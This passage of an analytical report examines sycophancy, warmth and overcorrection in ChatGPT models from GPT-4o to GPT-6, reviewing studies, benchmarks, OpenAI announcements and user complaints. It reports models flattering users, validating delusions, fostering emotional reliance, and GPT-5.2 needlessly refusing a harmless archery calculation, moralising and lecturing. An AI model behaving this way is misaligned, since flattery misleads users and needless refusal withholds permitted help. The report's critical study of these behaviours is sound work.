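The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were the same. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in crisis detection and advice safety are statistically significant, but the difference in empathy is not.

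Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes distress. GPT-4o missed the crisis in two of the five runs, and its average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini scored lower for advice safety mostly because it gave advice the grader thought it should leave to professionals. In the script about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 on that measure, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

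Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change and that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for lost empathy. Their null result rules out a large difference on their scale. A rough calculation from their figures puts the true gap between GPT-4o scoring 0.1 points higher and GPT-5-mini scoring 0.3 points higher. But several features of the study make it a poor test of what users noticed.

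The most important limitation is the system prompt, which instructed every model to "be warm" and give emotional support. Models that differ greatly without such an instruction can sound equally warm with it. The researchers say they measured default behaviour, but ChatGPT had its own system prompt, and users complained about how GPT-5 treated them without an instruction to be warm. The result is better evidence that GPT-5-mini could sound empathetic when asked than that it did so by default.

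Every model also had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so if GPT-4o's replies were unusually moving, they could score only slightly higher than a competent, caring reply from GPT-5-mini.

Keeman and Keeman tested different models from the ones most users were comparing in August 2025. Their GPT-4o was an API version from August 2024, several updates behind the one in ChatGPT. They describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but according to OpenAI's system card, mini models take over only after users reach their limits, and the mini model in the API is a reasoning version. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between the website and the API for GPT-4o, so Keeman and Keeman's results may not apply to ChatGPT.

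A language model did the grading, and the researchers did not compare its scores with those of human experts. They acknowledge that such graders can respond to stylistic signs of safety, including apologies, instead of substance. The paper discloses that the grading platform, EmpathyC, belongs to Keido Labs, a company founded by the first author, Michael Keeman. The researchers had expected GPT-4o to score higher for empathy, so there is no sign that they designed the study to get the opposite result. But Keido Labs could benefit if people believed that its platform detects problems that ordinary tests miss, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study with human raters.

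Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was more erratic and that users remembered its best moments. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, with a standard deviation of 0.73 compared with 0.63. However, o4-mini's scores varied more than either model's, and nobody campaigned for its return. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to few ordinary users having talked to o4-mini. They may be right, but this explanation is a guess because they did not study users.

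Their result for advice also seems to conflict with the website study, where harmful advice fell from 0.44 to 0.14 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The two teams tested different versions and meant different things by bad advice. A breathing exercise for a panic attack could lose points for overstepping a professional boundary without being harmful. The undergraduates also barely agreed on which advice was harmful, so neither result shows whether the newer models gave worse advice.

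### GPT-5.2 and later models

Nicholls and colleagues (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested five models, including GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2, in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. They gave each model the same escalating delusional conversation, with three different amounts of earlier dialogue, and had people rate the replies for risk and safety. The models fell into two distinct groups, with GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro in the riskier one. Futurism reported that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were far less likely to validate delusions.

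IBTimes UK reported that the conversations ran to more than 100 turns and that GPT-5.2 had refused to draft a letter based on the simulated patient's delusion. Giving every model the same history prevents an agreeable model from making its own test harder, as could happen when Kimi K2 responded to each reply. Using human raters avoids having one language model judge another.

The study covers only one kind of situation, though, and had not been peer reviewed when Futurism reported on it. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises it for testing just five models and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. A good result with a severely deluded user is also weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 would respond to someone with a sensible opinion.

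Long conversations remained a problem for at least one later model. In *DelusionEval* (2026), researchers built a test from the transcripts of 18 people. According to the Stanford project page, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less later in a conversation. The researchers caution that even a strong result would not show that a model is clinically safe.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is thinner. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found that it was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The summary gives no figures and doesn't specify which version Transluce tested. The version could matter because OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, and the October 2025 update may have greatly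 changed GPT-5's results without a change of name.

Digital Trends also reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These figures don't measure sycophancy on other subjects, and a model that always followed those policies could still praise a bad poem or approve a bad plan.

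In a small trial for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist found ChatGPT sycophantic in some ways but not others. It firmly rejected the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, even after the journalist claimed to have researched neuroscience. It also advised against quitting a secure job to build an app without funding or technical skills. But after one conversation, it judged the journalist's intelligence to be "clearly above average" and explained why at length, before admitting that it couldn't measure this.

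The trial included a simple check of whether ChatGPT mirrored the user's opinions. ChatGPT partly agreed that social media had made people happier, then answered "Broadly, yes" when the writer claimed in a new conversation that it had made them lonelier. The writer thought ChatGPT had moved slightly towards each opinion, but both answers are also consistent with a single position that social media does more harm than good. The trial used only five prompts and tried each once, so its results can only help decide what to test properly.

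### What the tests measured

Syco-bench, a public set of four sycophancy tests, measures how far a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position towards the user's, favours ideas the user claims as their own, and plays along with delusional statements. Models differed substantially on each test, but their results on one test generally didn't predict their results on another well. Either sycophancy has several fairly independent parts, or some of the tests don't measure it well. In both cases, a single score could hide the fact that a model had improved in one way but not in another.

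These tests provide good evidence that later models reinforced delusions less, but very little about whether they were colder, because none of them isolates tone. Keeman and Keeman's empathy score comes closest, but it also covers whether a reply recognises what the user feels. None of the audits reports how often the models objected needlessly either, so contrarianism could have increased while every score in the table improved.

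| Test | Tone | Agreement and flattery | Pushback | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophancy score | Not reported separately | Yes, as a single score | Not reported separately | Not part of this score |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Only emotional escalation | Praise and delusion reinforcement | Yes, but graders often disagreed | Harmful advice, calming and referral to help |
| Keeman and Keeman | Partly, through empathy | No | No separate score | Crisis detection, advice and boundaries |
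| Nicholls and colleagues | No separate result | Validation of delusions | Refusal of a delusional request | Human ratings of risk and safety |
| Transluce's study of GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Reinforcement of delusional beliefs | Not reported | Unhealthy dependence |
| Syco-bench | No | Taking sides, mirroring and favouring the user's ideas | Countering delusional statements | No separate score |

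## Making GPT-5 warmer and letting users choose

### The patch of 15 August 2025

On 15 August, eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. In its announcement on X, the company promised "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start", and said these were not flattery. It also said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

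The post included no figures and no description of the tests. OpenAI had published a sycophancy score at launch, and publishing the same score for the patched version would have let outsiders check the claim.

It would also have helped to know what OpenAI counted as flattery. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company did not explain how praising users' inputs differs from sycophancy. "Good question" is accurate if the model keeps it for good questions and harmless if everyone takes it as a polite opening, but it is flattery if the model says it about any question and people believe it. A test that ignored short compliments would find no rise in sycophancy however often the model gave them. In May, OpenAI had described sycophancy as going well beyond compliments, so a full test would have had to cover those other behaviors too.

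In October, OpenAI published results for the 15 August version on two new tests of deliberately hard cases. It scored 0.507 out of 1 on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) and 0.273 on mental health (signs of delusion, psychosis or mania). These are poor results, but OpenAI did not test the 7 August version, so nobody can tell whether the patch made them better or worse.

The reaction of people who liked the plainer GPT-5 is less well documented than the launch backlash. Tom's Guide reported a backlash against the patch. On OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 started a thread called *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The developer asked whether the change affected only the ChatGPT app and complained that "Great question!" was "leaking into responses" where it had not appeared before. The thread's title suggests the developer thought OpenAI had given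 in to the loudest users.

The patch did not satisfy everyone who missed GPT-4o either. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier* quotes one user who called the new manner surface-level "kindness" and said GPT-4o had been able to "read the room". Altman seemed to expect this. In a post that day, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, he said most users should like GPT-5 better soon, but "the real solution" was to let them customise ChatGPT's style much more.

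### GPT-5.1's warmer default

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025) described the Instant version as "warmer by default and more conversational", and said the Thinking version's default tone was also warmer and more empathetic. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) interpreted the changes as a direct response to users who had felt they were friends with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

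OpenAI illustrated the new tone with pairs of answers. When a user asked for relaxation tips, GPT-5 went straight to a list. GPT-5.1 Instant began, "I've got you, Ron", and called his stress normal "with everything you've got going on lately". The two models' tips were fairly similar.

A second pair differs in substance too. A user who had spilled coffee before a meeting asked whether everyone had thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people "probably" hadn't, praised the user for carrying on, and suggested keeping a stain pen on hand and a spare top at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered flatly that they hadn't, though it couldn't verify this. It added that most people "would crumble a bit" in that situation, that such moments make a person more likeable, and that anyone who noticed probably respected the user. It gave more reassurance than GPT-5, with no better grounds for it,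 and left out the practical advice.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticised both answers in *GPT 5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes*. He found the relaxation reply condescending and thought the coffee reply contained "outright problematic glazing". He considered the examples a bad sign because OpenAI had presumably picked its best ones. That is a fair criticism of the company's taste, but two selected answers can't show how often GPT-5.1 flattered people in ordinary use. Mowshowitz acknowledged that many others liked the new personality.

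### Emotional reliance got slightly worse

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published with the release, gives safety results but no sycophancy score, even though OpenAI had published one for GPT-5 and had just made the default tone warmer. The closest results are for emotional reliance and mental health. Higher scores are better, and a score of 1 means no reply broke OpenAI's rules.

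| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.688 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.883 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | 0.684 |

OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as slightly worse than the October version on both tests. The drop looks larger in the failure rates, which rose from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance and from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health. These were among the hardest cases OpenAI could find, typically very long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly, so failure rates in ordinary use would be far lower.

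Early measurements from A/B tests also suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October version on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. It launched the model and said it was investigating further.

It is unclear whether the warmer tone caused the extra emotional reliance. OpenAI also made the Thinking model warmer, and that model improved considerably on the mental health test. On emotional reliance, it did slightly worse in the hard cases but better in the A/B test, where OpenAI had high confidence in the improvement. GPT-5.1 also changed how the models reason and how well they follow instructions, so the results can't isolate the effect of tone.

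The tests are hard to assess from outside. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond the names of the categories. OpenAI also changed the tests, or how it ran them, within weeks. The 15 August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October document and 0.688 in the November one, so only scores from the same document are comparable.

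### What users can adjust

OpenAI introduced preset personalities with GPT-5 in August 2025. Maginative's *ChatGPT Just Got a Major Upgrade With GPT-5 and More Customization* lists five, including the default. The other four were Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). With GPT-5.1, OpenAI renamed these four Cynical, Efficient, Friendly and Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky.

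OpenAI began a small trial of finer controls in November. Its *ChatGPT release notes* report that users gained separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists on 19 December. Users can set each to more, less or default. Since 7 November, changes to presets and custom instructions have applied immediately to existing conversations as well as new ones.

| Control | What the user sets | What OpenAI says it leaves alone |
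|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Anything the user writes, such as their role, a preferred tone or the level of detail | No general list, since the user chooses the wording |
| Preset personality | One overall style | ChatGPT's abilities and safety rules, and usually the style of emails, code and other requested documents |
| Warmth and enthusiasm | More, less or default | ChatGPT's abilities. Turning either down should also keep answers as long and complete |

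These controls work together but can conflict. On its personalities help page, OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious answers, may override part of a preset.

OpenAI's own descriptions of its presets suggest that they affect what ChatGPT says, although the company maintains that a preset "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". Candid gives "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", and Friendly helps users to make their own decisions. The phone-repair entrepreneur, for example, might hear less about her thirty-hour working day if she chose Quirky instead of Candid.

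Some of the sample answers on the page also differ in their conclusions. One user asks whether they are overthinking an hour's silence after someone read their message. The Professional answer is yes, probably. The Efficient answer is that nobody can conclude anything without more information. Another question is whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. The Default answer is "Technically… maybe" and the Candid answer is "not really". These are single examples, and a model can give different answers to the same question even when the settings stay the same. Still, OpenAI chose them to show a difference in style.

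OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the warmth setting more narrowly, as a change in tone. More warmth makes the tone more sincere, kind and friendly, and less makes it more emotionally neutral. But the sample advice on job interviews also changes slightly. The warm version includes "You've got this" and recommends showing curiosity about the team. The neutral version leaves out the encouragement and adds advice to research the company and confirm logistics.

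### Instructions or training?

OpenAI has not fully explained how these controls work, but its account of an odd fault reveals much about one of them. After GPT-5.1's release, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to the Nerdy preset.

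Nerdy used a system prompt that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI had also encouraged this style with a reward signal in training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without either word. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

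The other third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers to people who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company also used some of the model's answers in later supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered the preset, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without it.

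So at least one preset combined instructions with training, and the training changed how ChatGPT spoke to everyone. Other presets may have had their own rewards, though OpenAI described only Nerdy's. If a reward for friendliness happened to favour agreement, the tendency to agree could spread in the same way. OpenAI has not reported any such case, but it would be much harder to notice, because a company can't count undeserved agreement as easily as mentions of goblins.

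The warmth and enthusiasm settings probably work mainly through instructions. OpenAI can't retrain a model each time a user changes a setting, so the user's choice must reach the model along with the conversation, most simply as a line in the system prompt. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* reported that the effect was instant, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI may also have trained its models to follow such lines well.

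Mowshowitz understood the presets to be essentially ready-made custom instructions. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* shows programmers how written instructions alone can produce something similar. One of its sample personalities, "Fact-Based", has nearly the same short description as Candid. Its instructions include "do not agree with claims that conflict with evidence", which is a rule about substance. OpenAI has not published Candid's prompt, but if it contains a similar line, choosing Candid would change how readily ChatGPT agrees.

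### Does more warmth mean more agreement?

OpenAI promises the "same capabilities" at every setting, but a model with the same capabilities might still be less likely to tell a hopeful user that her plan will fail. OpenAI reports no test of this on its help page or in its release notes. TechRadar's journalist spent a weekend with the controls and confirmed that they affect tone, finding that they could make ChatGPT sound like a human resources department or an overdramatic friend.

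Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* suggested trying the new settings if ChatGPT seemed sycophantic, but noted that it was unclear how much difference they would make. Turning down enthusiasm should reduce gushing compliments. ChatGPT might still endorse a bad plan with a curt "The plan works. Buy the van", and a user could easily trust that answer more without the compliments.

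A researcher could test fairly simply whether the warmth setting changes ChatGPT's judgment. With memory turned off, they could submit the van plan many times at each of the three settings, sometimes with an impossible forty repairs a day and sometimes with a sound eight. If ChatGPT approved the impossible plan more often at the warm setting, that setting would be making it more sycophantic. If it rejected the sound plan more often at the neutral setting, that setting would be making it more contrarian as well as plainer in tone. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues on warm and neutral styles can't answer this question, because it measured how people rated replies, not whether asking for warmth changes a model's verdict.

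### The case for choice, and who might choose badly

When GPT-5.1 came out, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, argued for giving users a choice in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. She wrote that one default clearly couldn't meet the needs of more than 800 million people. OpenAI's research had found that some users wanted extremely direct, neutral answers and others wanted empathy and conversation. The reactions to the August patch support her argument, since the same few words annoyed the developer on OpenAI's forum and seemed too shallow to a GPT-4o fan.

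Her research also exposes a weakness of presets, which apply to every conversation. She reported that most people need both styles and want a single assistant that adapts, with more empathy about health and more directness when searching. But someone who picks Efficient for work also gets it late at night, unless they change the setting or the model adapts by itself.

Simo also raised the main objection. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, but it was "pretty clear why that wouldn't be a good idea". She said OpenAI was still debating where to draw the line. Futurism reported that Altman had expressed a related worry on 10 August, saying that a small percentage of users could not keep a clear line between reality and fiction. Even one user in a thousand, a hypothetical figure, would be 800,000 people.

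One reader of Simo's post hoped that OpenAI would favour "adult agency" over paternalism. The reader saw ChatGPT as something like a friend and said its support at three in the morning left them with more patience for other people. They argued that if careful companies refused to provide such support, less scrupulous ones would. Another reader wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans, and found that a model's objections could become paternalistic when there was work to do.

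These replies are persuasive about warmth and help with routine tasks. They are weaker as a defence of choosing agreement, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often can't tell when they are getting too much of it. Search Engine Journal quotes a commenter who understood how language models work and still spent a weekend half believing he had discovered new physics with ChatGPT. A friend was unimpressed, and his wife got him to log off and go for a walk. He had never asked for flattery, and a menu would have helped him only if he had already suspected the problem.

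The people best able to use the controls against flattery may therefore be those who need them least. Mowshowitz had no obvious problem with flattery from GPT-5.1, and presumed this was because his custom instructions warned against it so strongly. He called adjustable settings "a great idea" if OpenAI could make them work, but said the old GPT-4o was too psychologically risky to keep. Those positions are compatible because a user is the best judge of whether emoji irritate her, but can't tell whether ChatGPT's feedback on her forecast is too favorable unless she already knows what is wrong with the forecast.

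OpenAI says presets don't change its safety rules. That should protect someone who shows signs of mania, whichever personality they choose. It offers less protection to the van's owner, whose plan is merely bad. The default also matters for anyone who never opens the menu. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, with more personalisation for some paying users. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

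Some of the people who had asked loudest for choice felt that the menu of personality presets didn't address their request. Mowshowitz described it as one size with an adjustable personality, and reported that a #keep4o supporter called Selta said no preset could replicate GPT-4o. By then, Selta was also upset about losing GPT-5, despite not having liked it.

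## Complaints that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 lecture and contradict

Some complaints about GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, resembled earlier ones about GPT-5. In the OpenAI forum thread *The model is getting better technically, but worse experientially*, one user found the answers fine but the interaction "much drier and more limited than before".

Other people objected to being comforted. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that Reddit users felt "infantilized" when they wanted only information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking, telling them to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling". One remarked that nobody had ever calmed down "in all the history of telling someone to calm down". Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a reviewer at Digital Trends switched to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, because of ChatGPT's "overbearing responses".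 A warmer default would not have helped these people, who were already getting more emotional language than they wanted.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and promised on X that it "reduces the cringe". The company acknowledged in its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that GPT-5.2 Instant had sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, sounded preachy, and made unwarranted assumptions about people's intentions or emotions. It also published full answers from both models to the same questions.

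### The dating and archery answers

When a user asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It described the city's dating scene, then added that none of this meant the user was "unlovable". The user hadn't claimed to be broken or unlovable, and might equally have been in despair or just grumbling after a dull date.

GPT-5.3's first sentence is also reassuring, although OpenAI wrote that the model "jumps straight into the answer" without the unhelpful opening. According to that sentence, many people struggle with dating there, including smart and attractive ones, and "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them". The main difference is that this reassurance is about people in general, so the user can accept the comfort or ignore it.

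The new answer may be more flattering than the old one. GPT-5.2 suggested that the user might be attracting the same emotionally unavailable type of person, or dating within too narrow a social circle. GPT-5.3 left out both suggestions and mostly blamed the city, timing and chance. It said that dating in San Francisco was harder for "high-quality people". It also mentioned that the user was about to move to New York, so it may have had personal information that GPT-5.2 lacked or didn't use. One pair of answers can't show which model flattered people more often, but this pair shows that removing an annoying phrase doesn't necessarily make an answer more candid.

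The other question was a request for help with "trajectory calculations for a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 offered to explain the physics but refused to help anyone hit a real target at long range, because that could "meaningfully increase weapon effectiveness". It offered alternatives, such as working with invented numbers or helping with a story. Then it asked whether the question was about real archery, and promised a "safe version" either way.

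GPT-5.3 simply agreed to help. Its reply included a request for details, such as the bow's draw weight and the distance to the target, and a worked example. It calculated that an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance, though a real one would typically travel 200 to 350 metres.

OpenAI described the fault here as a long preamble to an answer that GPT-5.2 "eventually" gave. That understates the change, because GPT-5.2 refused to do the calculation a real archer would want, while GPT-5.3 offered to do it. The refusal also protected very little, since GPT-5.2 printed the same range formula GPT-5.3 used, and anyone could have put a real arrow's speed into it.

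### Four faults with different remedies

For TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of ‘cringe’*, a journalist gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 five prompts, including "I just burned my toast". GPT-5.2 replied that one burnt slice "does not define your life or your abilities", and that every setback was a chance to "reset and try again". This reply is moralising because it draws a lesson from something that needed none. The table lists moralising separately from the other faults, which need different fixes.

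| Fault | Example from GPT-5.2 | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked-for reassurance | Telling the person who asked about dating that they weren't broken | Leaving the sentence out |
| Moralising | Turning burnt toast into a lesson about resilience | Giving the practical advice without the lesson |
| Needless refusal | Declining to calculate a real arrow's flight | Changing what the model is willing to do |
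| Wrong guess about the user's state of mind | Telling someone who wanted information to stop spiralling | Reading the message better, or asking |

The first two fixes mostly change tone, and the third changes substance. The fourth is harder, because a model that stopped saying "stop spiraling" might still give advice meant for someone who is upset.

One reply can also combine several faults with flattery. When the journalist mentioned forgetting some reusable shopping bags, GPT-5.2 answered, "You're not a terrible person", and said that reflecting on it showed concern for the planet. The reply offers reassurance for guilt the user may not feel, and adds an unearned compliment. If a company treated preachiness as too little agreeableness and trained the model to be nicer, it could easily get more replies like this.

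TechRadar found GPT-5.3 better, but it still said that burning toast "happens to everyone" and told someone with a smelly dishwasher that the problem was "very fixable". The journalist chose prompts likely to provoke such lines and reported one answer to each, so the test doesn't show how common they were.

### How a soothing answer can feel cold

People usually judge warmth partly by whether a reply responds to what they said. "You're not broken" denies something the user never claimed, so the user wonders why ChatGPT denied it. It also treats the user as a patient. Hall's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* pointed out that phrases like this were formulaic enough to become memes. Comfort that sounds the same whatever people say doesn't show them that ChatGPT is paying attention.

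Suppose the woman with the phone-repair van asks which month of her forecast looks weakest. ChatGPT replies that she isn't foolish for having a dream and should take a breath before they look at this together. The reply is gentle, but she could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT hadn't read the forecast.

Caution can have a similar effect. In the OpenAI forum thread *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, one user complained that GPT-5.3 would say "it sounds as if" they were in a sad situation even after they had made clear that they were. The user said it was "almost as if a doctor talks to you". The model has only the user's account of what happened, so the hedge is accurate, but someone describing a loss isn't asking to have it verified.

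As an example of the enthusiasm they missed, the same user said an older model would have told someone who was exercising that they would look like "a totally different person" in a few weeks. That promise is warm, but the model would have had no basis for it, so the user was partly missing sycophancy. GPT-5.3's version was flatter in tone but still promised results "quicker than you expect".

### Friendly wording with needless correction

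The longest complaint in the thread came from a user, Istand, who described GPT-5.3's fault as "pleasantly worded contradiction". When Istand carefully limited a claim with words such as "some people may", the model would reply that this was "only half right" because it didn't apply to everyone, presenting Istand's own qualification as a correction.

One of Istand's examples concerned a person's stated motive. As an invented example of the same kind, suppose a user writes that a colleague turned down a promotion and said it was because of the travel. The user adds that people can have several reasons for a decision, but this is the one she gave, and asks how the company could make the job more attractive. ChatGPT replies that it's thoughtful of the user to care, but that they are only half right, because she may have had other reasons.

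That is true, and the user has already said it. The model has replaced "she said it was the travel" with "it was only the travel" and objected to the stronger claim. The reply is friendly but contrarian. It would have been reasonable pushback if the user had insisted that nothing else could have influenced her. It would also have been useful if the user had asked, "Did I offend her?", because people often give polite excuses.

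Istand was happy for the model to point out possible oversights, but not for it to judge the user's reasoning. Istand wanted the model to present them as things to check and to allow that it might have misread the message. This was not a request for flattery or blind agreement.

### Misread intent or a habit of balance?

Users in the thread disagreed about the cause. Istand thought GPT-5.3 made needless corrections because it failed to recognise what people meant. Another user thought the model often understood well enough but was biased towards adding balance, however carefully the user had phrased a claim. This user also wanted to keep objections that engaged with their reasoning, since these had improved their thinking even when they didn't change the conclusion.

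A third user then accused the second of doing what Istand had complained about, by answering a weaker version of Istand's point. The second user denied it, but now also listed poor tracking of intent among the model's problems.

The thread contains some evidence for each diagnosis. Istand noticed that GPT-5.3 usually argued with a stated opinion but became "very friendly" when asked for advice. This suggests that opinions trigger a habit of arguing, since there is no obvious reason the model would understand requests for advice so much better. The second user could also make GPT-5.3 behave more like older models with careful prompting, so the model was probably capable of it.

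Someone using GPT-5.4 Thinking for Chinese fiction complained that it rewrote motives they had explicitly given, turning a character who acted out of fear into a strategic mastermind. A habit of balancing opinions can't explain that, since there was no opinion to balance, but GPT-5.4 may have had a different fault from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3.

A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the model to restate a user's claim before commenting on it. If the restatement drops the user's qualifications, the model probably misread the claim. If the restatement is accurate but the model still "corrects" the user, the habit of adding balance is the better explanation.

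Another user in the thread said they had sent GPT-5.3 a picture because two characters in a *Death Note* film resembled the singer Olivia Rodrigo and a man seen with her. According to the user, ChatGPT treated the comparison as a projection of their attraction to her. OpenAI had said it was reducing such guesses about people's states of mind. The user claimed that replies like the one they received could harm people's mental health more than sycophancy, but offered no evidence beyond their own annoyance.

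Like the #keep4o posts, the thread is evidence that some users have this complaint, but it can't establish how common the complaint is. Its few contributors also mostly described their conversations from memory. Without the transcripts, nobody can check whether the model ignored a clear qualification or the user left it out.

### Possible causes

Safety training is a plausible cause of the soothing language. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of distress and to use language that "feels supportive and grounding". GPT-5.2 may have inherited this behavior. Inc. Russia attributed GPT-5.2's manner largely to precautions that OpenAI took in response to lawsuits over users' mental health, but didn't cite OpenAI as a source.

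Even a model that is good at detecting distress would often soothe people who were fine. Suppose one message in a thousand comes from someone in distress, and the model recognises 95% of these but also misjudges 1% of ordinary messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would soothe 95 people who needed it and 999 who didn't. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance arises whenever distress is rare. A company might accept it, because missing a suicidal user is far worse than irritating ten calm ones. It could still make the mistakes less irritating, for example by having the model answer the question first and offer support afterwards.

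Training against sycophancy is a more plausible explanation for the needless corrections. If OpenAI rewarded later models for low sycophancy scores, as it did with GPT-5, they could have easily scored well by adding objections.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because GPT-5.3 could also approve too readily. In one example in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), a user shares some algebra and asks, "look okay?" GPT-5.3 calls the work "clean and correct", then finds that the answer fails when put back into the equation, and wrongly concludes that there is no solution. This doesn't prove sycophancy, since GPT-5.3 may have misread the algebra, but a model that had learned to object to everything would be unlikely to start with praise.

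Style instructions may also have contributed. In January 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.2's system prompt to request a chattier manner, which might have encouraged dramatic lines such as "The Brutally Honest Question", a heading in the dating answer. But the complaints could equally have come from people who used the model before that change.

OpenAI has confirmed GPT-5's distress training and sycophancy reward, and the January change to GPT-5.2's instructions, but it has not confirmed that any of them caused the complaints. It came closest when it described the preamble to the archery answer as "an attempt to explain its safety boundaries". Calling the later models' manner an overcorrection therefore goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI could test the idea by giving ordinary questions to versions of the model from before and after each change and counting the unwanted reassurances and corrections.

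### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI kept adjusting its models, and on 16 March 2026 it cut GPT-5.3's teaser phrases. The same day, Altman agreed with a user on X that ChatGPT's most distinctive feature was its humanity. He said he could feel this in the move from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”*. Istand also preferred GPT-5.4 Thinking, which still argued sometimes but far less often.

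GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May. OpenAI claimed it was more concise but kept its warmth, with fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and "gratuitous emojis". The company gave figures for accuracy, including 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 on high-stakes prompts, but none for tone. Three weeks later, it revised the model to make it sound more natural.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached paying users in July. OpenAI retuned it in August to give "more focused answers", according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). By September, Reddit users disagreed about whether ChatGPT still flattered people, TechRadar reported. Some found it much less agreeable, and one protested, "You are supposed to gaslight me." Others found it as sycophantic as ever, or thought the flattery had only become harder to notice.

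These users may all have been right about their own conversations, since they could have had different models, settings and memories. Some may also have been noticing compliments while others noticed disagreement, and one reply can contain both. When TechRadar's journalist claimed 15 years' experience in technology journalism, ChatGPT replied that this probably gave her a better eye than most for AI-written text, but still disputed that such text was usually easy to spot.

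In November, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December, and people mourned that model too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes one user who called it "the last great writing model" and another who relied on it for cybersecurity research. Some complained that its successor, GPT-6, summarised too much. The reasons users gave for missing GPT-5.6 Sol were mostly about quality. Outside testers had found it less likely to reinforce delusions, so users can evidently become attached to a model that is less prone to this.

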